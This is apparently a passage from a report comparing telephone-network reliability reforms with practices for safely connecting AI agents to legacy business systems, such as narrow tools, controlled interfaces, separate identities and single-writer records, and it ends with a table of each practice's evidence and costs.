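American telephone companies changed their operating practices more than their architecture. From April 1992 they had to report large outages to the FCC. The FCC also set up the Network Reliability Council, in which telephone companies and equipment makers compiled recommended practices for preventing common failures. Companies and manufacturers began jointly testing signalling equipment from different suppliers. These reforms addressed specific failings, such as Bell Atlantic apparently not knowing about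 the earlier failure in Los Angeles.

Judging by GAO's and Kuhn's figures, the damage from software failures then fell sharply. The comparison below separates the famous outages from the rest, assuming that GAO classed all the famous ones as software failures and used the customer counts that newspapers reported.

| Customers affected by software failures | 1990–1991 | April 1992–March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
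| AT&T, January 1990 | 21.7 million | – |
| Washington, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh, June and July 1991 | 10.0 million | – |
| All other software failures | 5.3 million | 5.2 million |

On these assumptions, the whole improvement came from not having another enormous outage. Ordinary software failures did about as much damage as before. The comparison is rough because GAO included smaller outages than Kuhn did.

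Two years is too short to show that enormous outages had become rarer. There had been two episodes in the previous two years. At the same rate, and if episodes were independent, the chance of none in the next two years would be e⁻², or about 14%. The reforms may well have helped, but luck could also explain the absence of further episodes.

Better evidence for joint testing comes from another field. Tang and colleagues built a new testing tool and used it to find 15 discrepancies between Spark and Hive. This is a count of faults found and doesn't show whether the testing prevented outages.

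Even if mandatory reports prevent no failures directly, they are also useful for recording those that no journalist would cover. Kuhn needed them to measure the share of failures due to each cause. Researchers cannot make the same calculation for agents from the AI Incident Database.

### Gradual releases, load limits and going back

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a small part of a system and widen the release only if nothing breaks. If a fault appears as soon as the change is installed, releasing to 1% of servers first can spare the other 99%. But a small first stage can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 1,000 days of a server's operation. Ten servers running for a week add up to 70 server-days, which gives only a 7% chance of seeing the fault. Running 500 servers for a week would raise the chance to 97%, but the change would no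 longer be confined to a small part of the system.

Gradual installation did not reveal the problems with Microsoft's July fix or the FAA's new routers. Waiting longer between stages would have helped only if the conditions that triggered those problems had occurred during the wait.

A staged release might have helped AT&T in a different way. All 114 switches were running the new software when the first one failed, so every switch that received the closely spaced messages was vulnerable. Switches still running the old software would probably have stayed up, even though the fault in the new software had gone unnoticed for a month. Such a failure spreads less easily when a smaller share of the switches is vulnerable.

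During a staged rollout, old and new versions run side by side, and nobody may have tested that combination. In Kuhn's data, mismatched versions and mistakes during upgrades did more damage than errors in the code. An old ledger may not allow a staged rollout, because it runs as one program on one database. The institution could instead give the agent work gradually, for instance by starting with one letter in every hundred.

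Load limits stop overloads from sustaining themselves. In the earlier example, retries doubled the load on a service from 700 to 1,400 requests a second, which kept the service down. Suppose the service, which can handle 1,000 requests a second, now accepts only 900 and quickly refuses the rest. Those 900 finish in time, so their senders stop retrying. Only 700 new requests arrive each second, so the backlog shrinks by 200 a second until it clears.

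Cutting traffic also stabilized AT&T's network in 1990 and the FAA's in 2026, but people did it by hand, hours after the trouble began. These recoveries are good evidence that reducing load can end this kind of failure, but they do not show how often an automatic limit would prevent one.

Limits can delay legitimate work. The benefits office whose agent corrected 40,000 postcodes in an afternoon could have protected its overnight letters by capping the agent at 500 changes a day, but the corrections would then have taken 80 days. If the agent had made 40,000 wrong changes before the office introduced the cap, the cap would also have slowed the repair, so somebody has to decide in advance whether repairs count towards it.

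Fast reversal, which means quickly returning to an earlier version, has the most field evidence of the three. Software caused a small share of telephone disruption, which Kuhn attributed mainly to quick recovery. But recovery included restarts, repairs and rerouted calls, so Kuhn's data do not isolate the effect of reversal.

Changes also get harder to reverse over time, as Microsoft's engineers found when they could not quickly remove a fix that was months old. A team must keep the old version available and make sure it can read any data the new one has written, which may prevent the team from changing the format of its records. An institution that rents a model depends on the supplier to keep the earlier version available.

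### Narrow agents and one way in

The simplest way to reduce the possible combinations of tool calls is to give each agent fewer tools. Going from ten tools to three cuts the possible sequences of four calls from 10,000 to 81. Gillespie and Perry found that GPT-5.4 chose tools better from a smaller catalogue, though part of the difference came from the scoring. They did not connect the agent to a ledger, so their test does not show that fewer tools prevent damage to old records.

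An agent that can only read supplier records and propose edits, such as a change to Harlow Paper's payment details, cannot redirect a payment by itself. But if a clerk needs two minutes to check each proposal, 200 proposals take almost seven hours, and the office saves much less work than it hoped. Splitting one broad agent into several narrow ones also has a drawback, because the agents must pass work to one another, and misalignment between agents was a common failure in Cemri and colleagues' runs.

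A second practice is to let the agent reach the old system only through a single controlled interface. The gates that helped in Reddy and colleagues' simulated airline operated at such an interface. The benefit depends on the agent having no other route into the system, but nearly all the agent projects that Dai and colleagues examined had more than one.

The interface can also offer business operations instead of access to individual fields. For suppliers, it could have one tool called "request a new bank account". A program behind the tool would send the warning to the old contact address, wait for an answer and only then allow the address to change. The clerks' unwritten rule would apply no matter what letter the agent had read. This design is an inference from the example, and staff would still have to tell the programmers that the rule exists. Each operation takes time to build, and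 if the interface fails, every agent that uses it stops working.

DFC relies on a similar restriction, allowing its boxes to communicate only through internal calls. But it also relies on programmers to make every box follow the rules. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* argues that engineers need specifications to divide a large system into parts and reason about each one, and that machine-learned components lack them. The interface therefore has to enforce an agent's rules from outside, because no one can inspect the model and confirm that it will always follow them.

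### Who is asking, and who may write

An agent with its own identity logs in under its own name, with its own permissions. Borrowing an employee's login creates a problem like the one caused by Bob's forwarding feature, which replaced Alice's address with Bob's and so defeated Carol's blocking. In both cases, a later check identifies the wrong party. Zave's rule against changing the source address suggests that each request should carry the agent's own name and, separately, the name of the employee it is working for, though applying the rule to agents is an inference.

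If each agent had its own identity, a payment system could refuse to let the same agent enter and approve a payment under two employees' logins. The PocketOS deletion and Amazon employees' complaints about Kiro also support limiting permissions, but neither measures how much harm separate identities would prevent.

Giving agents separate identities does not guarantee that they will judge independently. If one agent enters a payment and another approves it, but both use the same model and read the same forged letter, both may make the same mistake. The old software may also make separate identities awkward to set up. It might charge for every user, or offer only two levels of access, one for reading everything and one for changing everything.

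The last practice is to let only one program write each kind of record and have other programs send it requests. In the earlier example, an account held £500, and an agent adding a £100 refund erased a £20 fee that a batch job had just deducted. With a single writer, the agent would send a request to add £100, and the batch job would send one to deduct £20. The writer would handle the requests one at a time, so the balance would be £580 whichever came first.

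This works because each request describes a change. If the agent could still ask the writer to set the balance to £600, the fee would be lost as before. DFC was similar in that it usually divided stored data by feature. Zave lists overwriting a variable among the interactions that an architecture should eliminate automatically. An account balance is harder to divide because fees, refunds and payments all have to change it.

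The closest measurement for agents comes from Mohammadi and colleagues' test of locks, in which locking the whole task prevented every conflict but made agents wait. A single writer should prevent the same kind of conflict with shorter waits because it does not have to hold the record while a model runs, though this is an inference rather than one of their results. The larger drawback is that someone must change the old batch job to send requests to the writer, and programmers may be reluctant to touch a program that has run every night for 30 years.

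### Evidence and costs

The table lists practices with experimental results first, then those with evidence from working networks, then those supported mainly by argument. The order reflects how well the evidence isolates each practice's effect, not how large the effect would be in an institution. Most of the experiments used simulations or software without decades of customization. The field evidence comes from networks where many other things changed at the same time.

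| Practice | Best evidence | Cost in speed or usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at one controlled interface | Repeated trials in a simulated airline: success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% | Poor rules block correct changes, and every operation has to be built |
| Locks, or a single writer for each record | Simulated shop: whole-task locks prevented all conflicts. The single writer is untested there | Waiting, and changes to old programs |
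| Fewer tools for each agent | Controlled test of tool choice: 58.2% with 51 tools, 42.1% with 584 | Each agent does less, and agents must hand over work |
| Joint tests of neighbouring systems | 15 new discrepancies between Spark and Hive | Slower releases, and both owners must cooperate |
| Fast reversal | Telephone outage reports: software caused 14% of outages but 2% of customer-minutes | Old versions and data formats must remain usable |
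| Load limits | Cutting traffic stabilized the AT&T and FAA networks | Legitimate work waits or is refused |
| Distributed Feature Composition | Two AT&T services, described by their builders without a comparison group | Slower software at first, and a new architecture |
| Outage reporting and shared practices | Fewer customers affected after 1991, possibly by chance | Staff time, and disclosure of failures to competitors |
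| Staged rollout | Reasoning, and outages in which gradual installation did not reveal the fault | Weeks of delay, with two versions running together |
| Separate identities for agents | Reasoning, and incidents involving excess permissions | More accounts to manage, which old software may not support |
| Separating device, human and role in the requirements | One specification with nine features | Rigorous requirements, which old systems often lack |
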